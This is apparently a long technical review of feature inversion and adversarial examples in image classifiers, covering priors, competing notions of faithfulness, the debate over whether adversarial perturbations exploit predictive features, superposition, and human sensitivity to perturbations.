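The *prior*, p(x), describes how common x is among the inputs of interest. The other factor measures how closely Φ(x) matches Φ₀, and is largest when they are equal. Unrestricted inversion uses only this second factor. The negative logarithm of the product is a sum of two terms, one that measures the distance between the representations and one that penalises improbable images. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method minimises a sum of this form.

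In the two-variable example, Φ(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10x₂ and the target is 1. Now let x₂ vary a little instead of always being zero. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Apart from a constant,

log p(x) = −x₁²/2 − x₂²/(2 × 0.01²)

The log prior, up to an additive constant, is −0.5 for the natural preimage (1, 0) and −49.0 for the adversarial preimage (0.0099, 0.099). Both inputs match the target exactly, but the prior favours the natural one by a factor of e⁴⁸·⁵, or about 10²¹.

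The posterior also shows how precisely the representation determines x₁, which a single preimage cannot show. Among inputs with a representation of 1, x₁ has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10. That uncertainty comes from the small variation in x₂, which the network multiplies by ten.

The factor of 10²¹ depends heavily on the assumed spread of x₂. With a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.01, the prior would favour the natural preimage by a factor of only about 140. With 0.1, the two preimages would be almost equally probable. So a prior can reliably exclude adversarial inputs only if it describes the directions in which natural data vary least, and these are hard to measure for photographs.

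In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) treat inversion as a problem of this kind, since many images can have the same features, their word for a representation. An older approach trains a second network to predict the image from the features, with a squared error on the pixels. This network returns roughly the average of the images that fit, which is blurry wherever they differ. Perera and colleagues instead estimate the centre and spread of those images, then generate one of them from a random draw. Their method has to invent any detail that the features don't determine, so this detail can change between draws.

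### Three meanings of "faithful"

People on both sides of the dispute want inversions to be faithful, but they use the word in different ways. An inverted image can be:

- *faithful to the target*, if its representation matches Φ₀;
- *faithful to the network*, if it reflects the network without added assumptions about what inputs look like;
- *faithful to natural data*, if it reflects how the network treats the kind of data it was trained on.

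The two-variable example shows how these aims conflict:

| | Search from (0, 0) without a prior | Most probable preimage under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Result | (0.0099, 0.099) | (0.990, 0.001) |
| Faithful to the target? | Yes, it matches exactly | Yes, it matches exactly |
| Faithful to the network? | Apparently, because nobody specified what inputs look like | No, because the result depends on the assumed spread of each variable |
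| Faithful to natural data? | No, because x₁ looks like 0 | Yes, because x₁ is close to 1 |

A match with the target is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is weak evidence for the other two. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for labels instead of representations. Three methods each changed a handwritten 9 until a classifier was highly confident that it was a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, and another looked like an adversarial example. The third, from a method that relies on a separate generative model, looked much more like a real 7. All three met this goal equally well, so the classifier's output could not show which of them best explained the classifier.

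Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same point about a method in which one network describes a language model's activations in English and another tries to rebuild them from the description. They argue that a successful reconstruction proves only that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, and that the text could still describe them wrongly. A feature adversary is an extreme case because it identifies the guide's representation almost perfectly but looks like the source image to a person.

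A natural appearance doesn't establish faithfulness either. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, from *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people. They argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would not need it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the most harmful kind. They give the example of a judge who relies on a model's explanation for its prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

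An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems applies a similar criticism to activation maximisation. Researchers try many adjustments and keep those that make the images easier to understand, so clear images are weak evidence that the network's units have clear meanings. The essay still describes the images as valuable exploratory research.

Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between regions of the input space. Faithfulness to natural data fits this proposal because it only requires an explanation to hold for inputs like the training data.

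### The objection that priors are unfaithful

Engstrom and colleagues object that inversions made with a prior are "not fully faithful to the model". They argue that a prior makes it difficult to separate the model's contribution from its own, and that it may suppress useful features in the representation. The two-variable example supports them. With the same network and target, changing the assumed standard deviation of x₂ from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the most probable preimage from (0.990, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.05).

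However, some assumptions remain even without an explicit prior. In a linear network, gradient descent ends at the preimage closest to its starting point. This is also the most probable preimage under a prior centred on the starting point with the same spread in every direction. An unrestricted search therefore gives the same result as a search with that prior, which describes photographs badly.

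The choice of units also affects where the search ends. If we measure x₂ in hundredths, both variables have a standard deviation of 1, and the representation becomes x₁ plus a tenth of the new variable. The same search from (0, 0), still without a penalty, now ends at (0.990, 0.001) in the original units. *Feature Visualization* explains more generally that a change of coordinates does not change the solutions but can affect which one a search reaches.

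Only the complete set of preimages is free of such choices. In the example, this is the whole line x₁ + 10x₂ = 1. For a photograph, the set has far too many dimensions for anyone to look through. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) try to cover more of the inputs that produce a given output, partly by adding random vectors that a layer's weights cancel out. Their methods produce random-looking images with near-perfect classification scores, which the paper presents as an advantage because it reveals vulnerabilities. But a person who sees only a few of these images learns little about how the network responds to photographs.

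The prior can also come from the network itself. Altmeyer and colleagues treat a classifier's logits as if they defined a probability distribution over images, in which a higher logit for a class makes an image more probable for that class. They call an explanation faithful if it is a typical sample from this distribution. Their search favours images that the classifier rates highly, so the results are "only as plausible as the model permits". According to *Counterfactual Training* (2026), the explanations are plausible if and only if the model has learned representations that align with plausible ones. The method puts faithfulness to the network first and does not guarantee faithfulness to natural data, so with an ordinarily trained network it may still return something that looks adversarial.

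The objection is correct about faithfulness to the network. It is much weaker if the goal is faithfulness to natural data, because the prior is meant to describe those data. Meeting that goal depends on how accurately the prior describes them. A prior that smooths every image, for example, could make it look as if a layer had discarded fine texture that it had kept.

### Do the premises hold?

The premise about the purpose of inversion assumes that a network handles only the kind of data it was trained on, which is often untrue after release. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that many failures in deployment may come from unfamiliar features or from attackers. A spam filter, for example, routinely receives messages designed to deceive it.

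The prior also changes when the expected inputs change. Suppose that one input in a million comes from an attacker, and that x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the attacker's inputs. Under the new prior, the natural preimage is about 10⁷ times as probable as the adversarial one, instead of 10²¹ times. If the attacker supplies one input in a hundred, the factor is about 1,000. Even at these odds, anyone responsible for the system's security has to take adversarial preimages seriously.

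The premise about training is broadly reasonable, although the evidence from photographs is rough. But the network's weights still determine its response to every input, including those for which training leaves its behaviour unspecified. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that shows why ignoring such responses can be right and why it can be dangerous.

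A bank scores loan applications by gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and by income. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the classifier discriminates severely against women, and anyone who inspects its gradient can see this. The bank then adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and changes the weights to

0.9 (gender), 400.1 (income), −1,000 (tax)

For every real applicant, the extra 400 times income exactly cancels 1,000 times the tax, so every decision stays the same. But judging by the gradient, gender now seems hardly to matter. Anders and colleagues prove that the same kind of manipulation is possible when the data manifold is curved.

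The proposed remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data manifold. In the example, this gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) both for the manipulated classifier and for the original one with a weight of zero on tax. In this case, restricting the explanation to natural data reveals the discrimination that the unrestricted explanation hid.

Explanations based only on consistent applications would also miss another defect, which an unrestricted search would find at once. An applicant who understates the tax by 0.01 raises the score by 10, compared with a total difference of 1.8 between men and women. If the score is the log-odds of approval, an increase of 10 can turn a likely refusal into near-certain approval.

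The most disputed premise is that adversarial preimages work only through unspecified behaviour. Sabour and colleagues' results support it, because they could make feature adversaries for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations exploit patterns that help to predict labels on natural data. If so, a prior that removes these patterns also removes part of what the network learned. Explainable Intelligent Systems likewise warns that nobody has conclusively shown that the high-frequency patterns are absent from natural images.

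### Hidden triggers

Casper and colleagues trained 12 defects, called *trojans*, into a network, so they knew what an explanation ought to reveal. A trojan is a hidden rule that connects a particular trigger in an image to a wrong label. For example, a small smiley face anywhere in a picture made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. For each patch trigger like this one, the researchers had added the patch to only one of every 3,000 training images. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

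A method that only analyses a collection of photographs can't find such a trigger unless some of the photographs contain it. Even when Casper and colleagues supplied images with the trigger, most of 16 tools for highlighting important pixels did little or no better than a simple edge detector. The researchers then tested seven methods that generate images from scratch and so don't need examples of the trigger.

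The method that performed best on average searched the internal codes of an image generator, which is a kind of natural-image prior. So a prior doesn't necessarily hide defects, and can make them easier for people to recognise. But Casper and colleagues deliberately chose triggers that people can recognise, such as a strawberry, a fork or the texture of wood. A prior that favours smooth images would make a trigger of a few isolated pixels much less probable, so a search using that prior could easily miss it.

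### Which questions call for exclusion?

A related dispute over how to calculate *Shapley values*, which are used to explain predictions, offers some guidance. Shapley values divide a model's prediction among its inputs by measuring how much each input adds, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. The calculation has to fill in the inputs that haven't been revealed yet. *Observational* values fill them in with what usually accompanies the revealed inputs. *Interventional* values fill them in without regard to the revealed inputs, so they can test the model on combinations that never occur.

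Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between observational and interventional values depends on the question being asked. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, which is correlated with inputs it did use. Observational values assigned body mass index some importance, and interventional values assigned it none.

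In a second test, hypothetical loan applicants changed the inputs that an explanation ranked as most important. Their predicted risk of default fell much more when they used interventional values than when they used observational values. But when Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, the observational ranking identified more of those 40 than the interventional ranking did. The aim in that case was to learn about biology, and many different models could have fitted the data equally well.

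The gene example goes beyond faithfulness to natural data because it uses the model only to study the world, whereas an inversion is still meant to explain the network. The general lesson still applies, and researchers still disagree about which values to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes interventional values as natural for debugging and for discovering a model's mechanism, and conditional values (its term for observational values) as natural for measuring importance under the observed data.

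Excluding adversarial inputs from feature inversion is right when the question concerns ordinary inputs. Someone who wants to know what a layer retains about photographs, or why a network treats two of them alike, needs preimages that could be photographs. The same is true for someone testing privacy. In the systems that Perera and colleagues study, a camera or phone sends features to a server instead of the picture, and many people assume that this protects the picture. Testing that protection requires natural preimages, because an adversarial one would reveal nothing about the scene to an attacker. The tester must still compare the preimages with the original pictures, because a realistic face may be partly invented.

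Excluding adversarial inputs is wrong when studying how a network could fail. Security tests, searches for hidden triggers and comparisons of how two networks respond to unusual inputs all need the inputs that a natural-image prior suppresses. Exclusion is also wrong when testing whether a network relies on patterns that people can't see, because the search can't find patterns that the prior removes. Some investigations need searches both with and without the restriction. An auditor of the bank's classifier would find the discrimination by considering only consistent applications, and the extreme sensitivity to the tax entry by allowing inconsistent ones.

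## Do adversarial perturbations show what a network has learned?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. If an adversarial perturbation reverses such a pattern, the network learned its response from real data, and the perturbation looks meaningless only because people don't use the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues therefore reject the premise that adversarial inputs work only through behaviour that training left unspecified.

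### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. In their usage, a *feature* is any function f that turns an image into a single number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Writing E for the average over the data, a feature is *ρ-useful*, for some positive ρ, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is *γ-robustly useful* if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

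E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A *useful, non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition but fails the second even for γ = 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

A variant of the two-variable example has one feature of each kind. Suppose x₁ is normally distributed around y with standard deviation 1, and x₂ is independently distributed around 0.01y with standard deviation 0.01. After rescaling, the average E[y · f(x)] is 0.71 for both features. An attacker who can change each variable by up to 0.02 lowers this average to 0.69 for x₁ and to −0.71 for x₂.

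The best classifier for these data weights each variable by its mean divided by its variance, so it uses the sign of

x₁ + 100x₂

It is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only x₁, but its accuracy falls to 49% under the attack. In the original example, x₂ was always zero and its coefficient was arbitrary. Here training makes the coefficient large because x₂ varies so little that even a tiny difference is strong evidence about the label. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the distance that best separates the classes.

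### Training on inverted images

To test whether real data contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10 by feature inversion. They started with a robust network, trained on adversarially altered images to resist small perturbations. For each training image, they picked another at random and adjusted it over 1,000 steps to bring its representation in the network's second-to-last layer close to the first image's. They gave the result the first image's label. Since the second image was chosen at random, any pattern that the adjustment left unchanged should have been useless for predicting that label.

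The researchers then trained a new network on these images by the ordinary method and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with inversions of an ordinary network. The last two columns give the accuracy under attack, with l2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5:

| Training method and images | No attack | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
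| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, inversions of a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, inversions of an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training on images made by inverting a robust network produced a moderately robust classifier. Vulnerability to adversarial perturbations must therefore depend partly on the training data, not only on the training method.

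The control is more relevant to feature inversion. Its images tended to resemble the random starting images instead of the targets, so most of the labels would look wrong to a person. Unrestricted inversion usually returns misleading images of this kind. Yet a network trained only on these images classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. The researchers got the same results with new networks of a different design, so it is unlikely that the images merely encoded the first network's weights. Training on inversions that started from noise gave an accuracy of only 45.6%, possibly because those images were so unlike photographs.

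### Training on apparently wrong labels

The better-known experiment uses ordinary adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image and altered the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an l2 limit of 0.5, so that an ordinary network gave it the target label. They then relabeled the image as the target class. To a person, the resulting training set would look like normal photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

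In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other, each class had a fixed target, the next class in the list, so that every picture of a cat, for example, had the same wrong label. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad groups of animals, with a budget of 3. The accuracies on ordinary test images were:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
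|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet if the classes were equally common. The next-class version is the stricter test because a network that learned from the visible content of its training images would shift every label by one place and get almost every test image wrong. Instead, the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When the researchers made the perturbations with a robust network, the new network gave the true label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%.

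These results are hard to explain if the perturbations only exploit arbitrary behaviour in one network. A second network would then have learned to rely on something unrelated to the labels of natural images, and would have done badly on those images. So at least some ordinary attacks add patterns that predict labels. The experiment doesn't measure how much of a normally trained network's accuracy depends on those patterns. A network may learn a faint pattern when the obvious ones are misleading, but depend on it much less when both predict the correct label.

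One objection is that the second network merely copies the first through the altered images. Replying to several critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that a kind of copying takes place. They argue that this supports their case, because copying features that don't generalise would have produced a network that doesn't generalise. The objection does rule out the idea that the altered images could teach a network without any help from the original labels, since the first network learned from correctly labelled photographs and the perturbations passed on part of what it had learned.

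The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. If different networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, an attack that reverses those features should work on all of them.

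### Leakage from robust features

A perturbation can also change robust features slightly. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by only 0.1. If the target labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. After the attack, it is 0.1 higher on average in images labelled "cat" and 0.1 lower in images labelled "dog". A network might learn to use the feature from this small difference and then use it to classify ordinary photographs, where the feature is strong.

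Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this on the CIFAR-10 versions. He trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only the ten features of another, robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be verified by calculation. With random targets, the new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. Some of the 63.3% in the original experiment may therefore come from robust features, and more complex robust features might account for a larger share. With the next class as the target, accuracy was only 6.8%, worse than guessing.

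The low figure is expected because an image of a cat labelled as the next class still has a cat's robust features, and a change of 0.1 can't reverse them. Leakage therefore doesn't explain the 43.7%, and Goh considered it plausible that non-robust features produced most of it.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

A more serious limitation emerged from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained one CIFAR-10 network f to attack and ten more of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. His attack minimises

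L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target t, while the second keeps the other ten on the correct label y. A pattern that all the networks use would raise the second term, so the search has to find weaknesses that only f has.

With an l∞ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on the network f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But only 0.8% of the attack's images made a freshly trained network give the target label, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

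Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks:

| Attack used to make the training images | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new networks learned almost nothing useful from his perturbations and relied on the visible content instead. His l2 budget was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so his figures for PGD aren't directly comparable with their 43.7%.

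These adversarial examples fail to transfer largely because the attack penalises any change that affects the other ten networks. The important finding is that nearly every image still has an adversarial version, within the usual budget, that exploits only the peculiarities of one network. Nakkiran concludes that PGD finds features, but that "bugs are abundant as well".

Nakkiran also constructed a case in which the data contain no vulnerable patterns. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. When he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. After a single pass through the data, the network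 was still robust.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis was that some adversarial examples would remain even if the bugs were fixed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their proposed link between transfer and useful features, since these perturbations do not transfer and a new network does not learn from them. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. They have not settled how much of a typical perturbation comes from useful features and how much from bugs.

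Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature is more fundamental. Suppose that in the original two-variable example, where x₂ is always zero in natural data, x₁ predicts the label. The function x₁ + 10x₂ predicts the label equally well, but a small change in x₂ can reverse its prediction. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, this function is a useful, non-robust feature, even though x₂ carries no information. Nakkiran argues that every data set has "non-robust features" in this sense, so we can learn nothing about the data from their existence.

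Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the formal definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their next-class experiment rules them out as an explanation. An attack on x₁ + 10x₂ would change mostly x₂ and leave x₁ with its original value. A network trained on the perturbed inputs would learn either the useless x₂ or the wrong label for x₁, and would fail on natural data. The experiment is therefore better evidence for faint predictive patterns than the definition is.

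### Superposition

Another account starts from how a network stores what it has learned. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than its representation has dimensions. Each feature i has its own direction vᵢ, and the representation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature. Since there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, reading off feature j gives

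aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

Interference is the sum of the contributions that other active features make to a target feature because they overlap with it. It usually stays small in natural images because only a few features are active at once. But if 50 unrelated features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them at a strength of 0.2, the interference is 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, and the network behaves as if the target feature were fully present.

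In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks where they could calculate the true label of any input, even after an attack. When the middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, PGD's perturbations closely matched the best ones predicted from the interference, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the middle layer had one dimension for each class, the networks stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the true label.

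The account also predicts when attacks transfer from one network to another. When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used only the output weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight. For instance, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when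 it had ten, one for each class. Superposition of the classes therefore explains little about attacks on the network with the wider layer, though features in earlier layers could still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced both. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, ResNet-18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of features in a large dictionary. The autoencoders made smaller errors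 on robust versions of ResNet-18, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. That is plausible, but training against attacks also changes a network in other ways, some of which could make its activations easier to rebuild.

Their measurement of active features is more direct. In the last stage of the ordinary network, the autoencoder used an average of 126 features for an unaltered image and 351 for one altered by PGD. An attack that works through interference should activate many extra features, as PGD did here.

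Gorton and Lewis also suggest that a second network can learn something true from the relabelled images if the perturbations weakly activate many features that the first network normally uses for real objects. This explanation doesn't need a separate set of faint patterns in the photographs. Stevinson and colleagues similarly suggest that the same feature could be robust or brittle depending on the direction in which a network stores it. Whether superposition is the cause or Ilyas and colleagues are right, the perturbation reflects what the network has learned. It mainly reflects patterns in the data if Ilyas and colleagues are right, but it also reflects how the network packs its features together if superposition is the cause.

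### Are people swayed by the same perturbations?

If perturbations contain patterns from natural images, people might also respond to them slightly. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often predict the label a network had given an adversarial image. However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance once its experiments controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Many of the images were also obviously artificial or altered, so people could guess from colours and textures.

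Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used subtler changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In the most informative experiment, with 389 participants, neither version showed the animal or object they asked about. For example, they might alter one copy of an omelette photograph to push a group of networks towards classifying it as a cat, and the other to push them towards truck. They sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Consistently choosing the less distorted version would not help, because the right choice depended on the question.

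With a budget of 2 colour steps, people chose the networks' favoured version 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This effect is conventionally small (Cohen's d = 0.18). A network that wasn't used to make the images favoured the same version 85.3% of the time. Across all budgets from 2 to 16 steps, people's average bias was between 5 and 7 percentage points above chance, and it grew with the budget. When people named what was in a single altered image, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

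People are therefore sensitive to something in the perturbations, but far less so than networks. When people chose between perturbations from a vision transformer and from a convolutional network, they picked the transformer's as the better match for the target class about 61% of the time. The transformer's changes tended to follow the edges of objects, so part of the effect may come from faint but visible shapes. That would make the experiment weaker evidence for patterns that people can't see at all.

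Much larger effects appear when a robust network guides the changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. With an l2 budget of 30, changes from a robust network made people choose a different category about 90% of the time. Changes aimed at a particular category produced that answer 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. A budget of 30 amounts to a typical change of about 20 colour steps in every value, so the changes were visible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that images made by common attacks to fool leading robust networks often fooled people too.

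Evidence from models of the brain suggests that ordinary networks have many peculiarities of their own. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted networks to brain scans to predict how areas that respond to faces, bodies or places would react to a picture. All the models predicted real scans about equally well. Yet an imperceptible perturbation that greatly changed one ordinary model's prediction usually didn't affect the others, whereas perturbations from robust models did carry over. The study didn't measure the brain's responses to the altered pictures, so for those pictures it compares the models only with each other.

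### Predictive patterns in unnatural images

A perturbation can exploit a pattern that predicts labels and still take an image off the data manifold, because the pattern's strength or its combination with other features may be unnatural. In the example with the classifier x₁ + 100x₂, a typical input of class +1 is (1, 0.01). An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower x₂ to −0.09. On natural data, a negative x₂ is evidence for class −1, but that class's average is −0.01, and −0.09 is eight standard deviations below it.

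A more careful attacker could stop at x₂ = −0.02, a normal value for class −1, and the score would already be −1. In a photograph, however, thousands of visible details would still belong to the original class while the faint pattern belonged to another, and a camera would hardly ever record that combination. Likewise, Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit superposition to lie off the manifold because they activate features in combinations that natural images don't produce.

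Nakkiran's results indicate that the network's response to an off-manifold change may also be partly arbitrary. He thinks of the gradient as having one part along the manifold, which carries information about the target class, and a random part that points off it. For example, an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky, and also add meaningless noise. The example with x₁ and x₂ suggests that this division is too simple, since a direction in which natural images hardly vary can also carry information. Still, a single perturbation can contain both kinds of change.

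This supports Ilyas and colleagues' criticism that natural-image priors, such as the one in Mahendran and Vedaldi's feature inversion method, can hide part of what a network has learned. In the example, the representation of (1, 0.01) is 2, and each variable contributes half of it. Inverting it with a crude prior that assumes x₂ is always zero would give (2, 0), which makes the network seem to rely on x₁ alone. An accurate prior would give (1, 0.01) and preserve the pattern.

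But a person looking at the accurate result still wouldn't notice an x₂ of 0.01. Allowing adversarial inputs wouldn't help, because an unrestricted search would return an exaggerated version of the faint pattern along with visible content from its starting input. Ilyas and colleagues' inversions of an ordinary network looked like randomly chosen photographs with the wrong labels, and only training a second network on them revealed how much information about the labels they contained.

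## How do inversion methods keep adversarial inputs out?

Training a network to resist perturbations makes its inversions look more natural, but it also changes the network under study. Most methods leave the network unchanged and restrict the images that the search can return. *Feature Visualization* arranges these restrictions on a spectrum. At one end, an unrestricted search returns adversarial inputs. At the other, the researcher only picks examples from a collection of real images. Penalties on fine patterns, random transformations of the image, and models trained on real images fall in between, roughly from weakest to strongest.

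### Penalties on size and roughness

In the two-variable example, with the representation x₁ + 10x₂ and a target of 1, a very simple penalty is enough. Suppose the search minimises

(x₁ + 10x₂ − 1)² + λx₂²

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only at (1, 0), so any positive λ moves the answer to the natural preimage.

The size of λ still matters because the search can run for only a limited number of steps. With λ = 1, gradient descent from (0, 0) first goes almost to the old adversarial preimage, then needs about 48,000 steps to close 99% of the gap to (1, 0). With λ = 100, it needs about 1,850 steps.

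The penalty must also apply to the right variable. A penalty on overall size, x₁² + x₂², with a weight of 1 gives (0.0098, 0.098), which is still adversarial because the smallest preimage is adversarial. A penalty on x₂ removes real detail along with adversarial detail. If the original input was (0.9, 0.01), its representation is also 1, so the search still returns (1, 0).

In photographs, fine patterns largely play the part of x₂. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise a sum of three terms, which, apart from a scaling factor, is

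‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + a · Σ |xᵢ|⁶ + b · V(x)

The first term measures the mismatch with the target. The second is an *α-norm* penalty, with α = 6, on the mean-subtracted image. Doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64, so this term mainly prevents extreme values. It does not depend on how the values are arranged, so rearranging the pixels of a smooth gradient into a checkerboard-like pattern would leave the penalty unchanged.

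The third term, *total variation*, compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

V(x) = Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2)

With β = 2, the penalty for a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel along a row is about 2,000 times the penalty for a smooth wave of the same amplitude that repeats every 100 pixels.

The standard choice is β = 1, but it left isolated spikes in the inversions. Suppose that brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1, so it doesn't discourage the jump. In two dimensions, the solution with the lowest penalty concentrates sharp changes around a small boundary, which produces a spike. With β = 2, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the total for the ten steps is only 0.1. This removes the spikes but also blurs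 real edges.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's representations of 100 photographs with three weights on total variation. The average errors, as a share of the typical distance between the representations of two images, were:

| AlexNet layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolution | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Last pooling layer | 16.6% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
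| Last layer | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

A strong penalty ruins the match at the first layer, which retains fine detail, but does little harm at the last layer. The researchers therefore used weak penalties for early layers and strong ones for late layers, choosing the weights partly by eye. When they made the penalty much weaker for the deepest layers, the inversions still matched their targets very well but barely resembled natural images.

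In Mahendran and Vedaldi's follow-up paper, 13 people compared inversions made with no penalty, a weak one or a strong one, and chose the image whose content was easier to understand. They preferred some penalty to none at all four layers tested, and a strong one at the deepest. When the penalty was suitably weighted, the network gave most inversions, usually more than 80%, the same label as the original image. A matching label doesn't show that an inversion is natural, since a feature adversary can also have its target's label.

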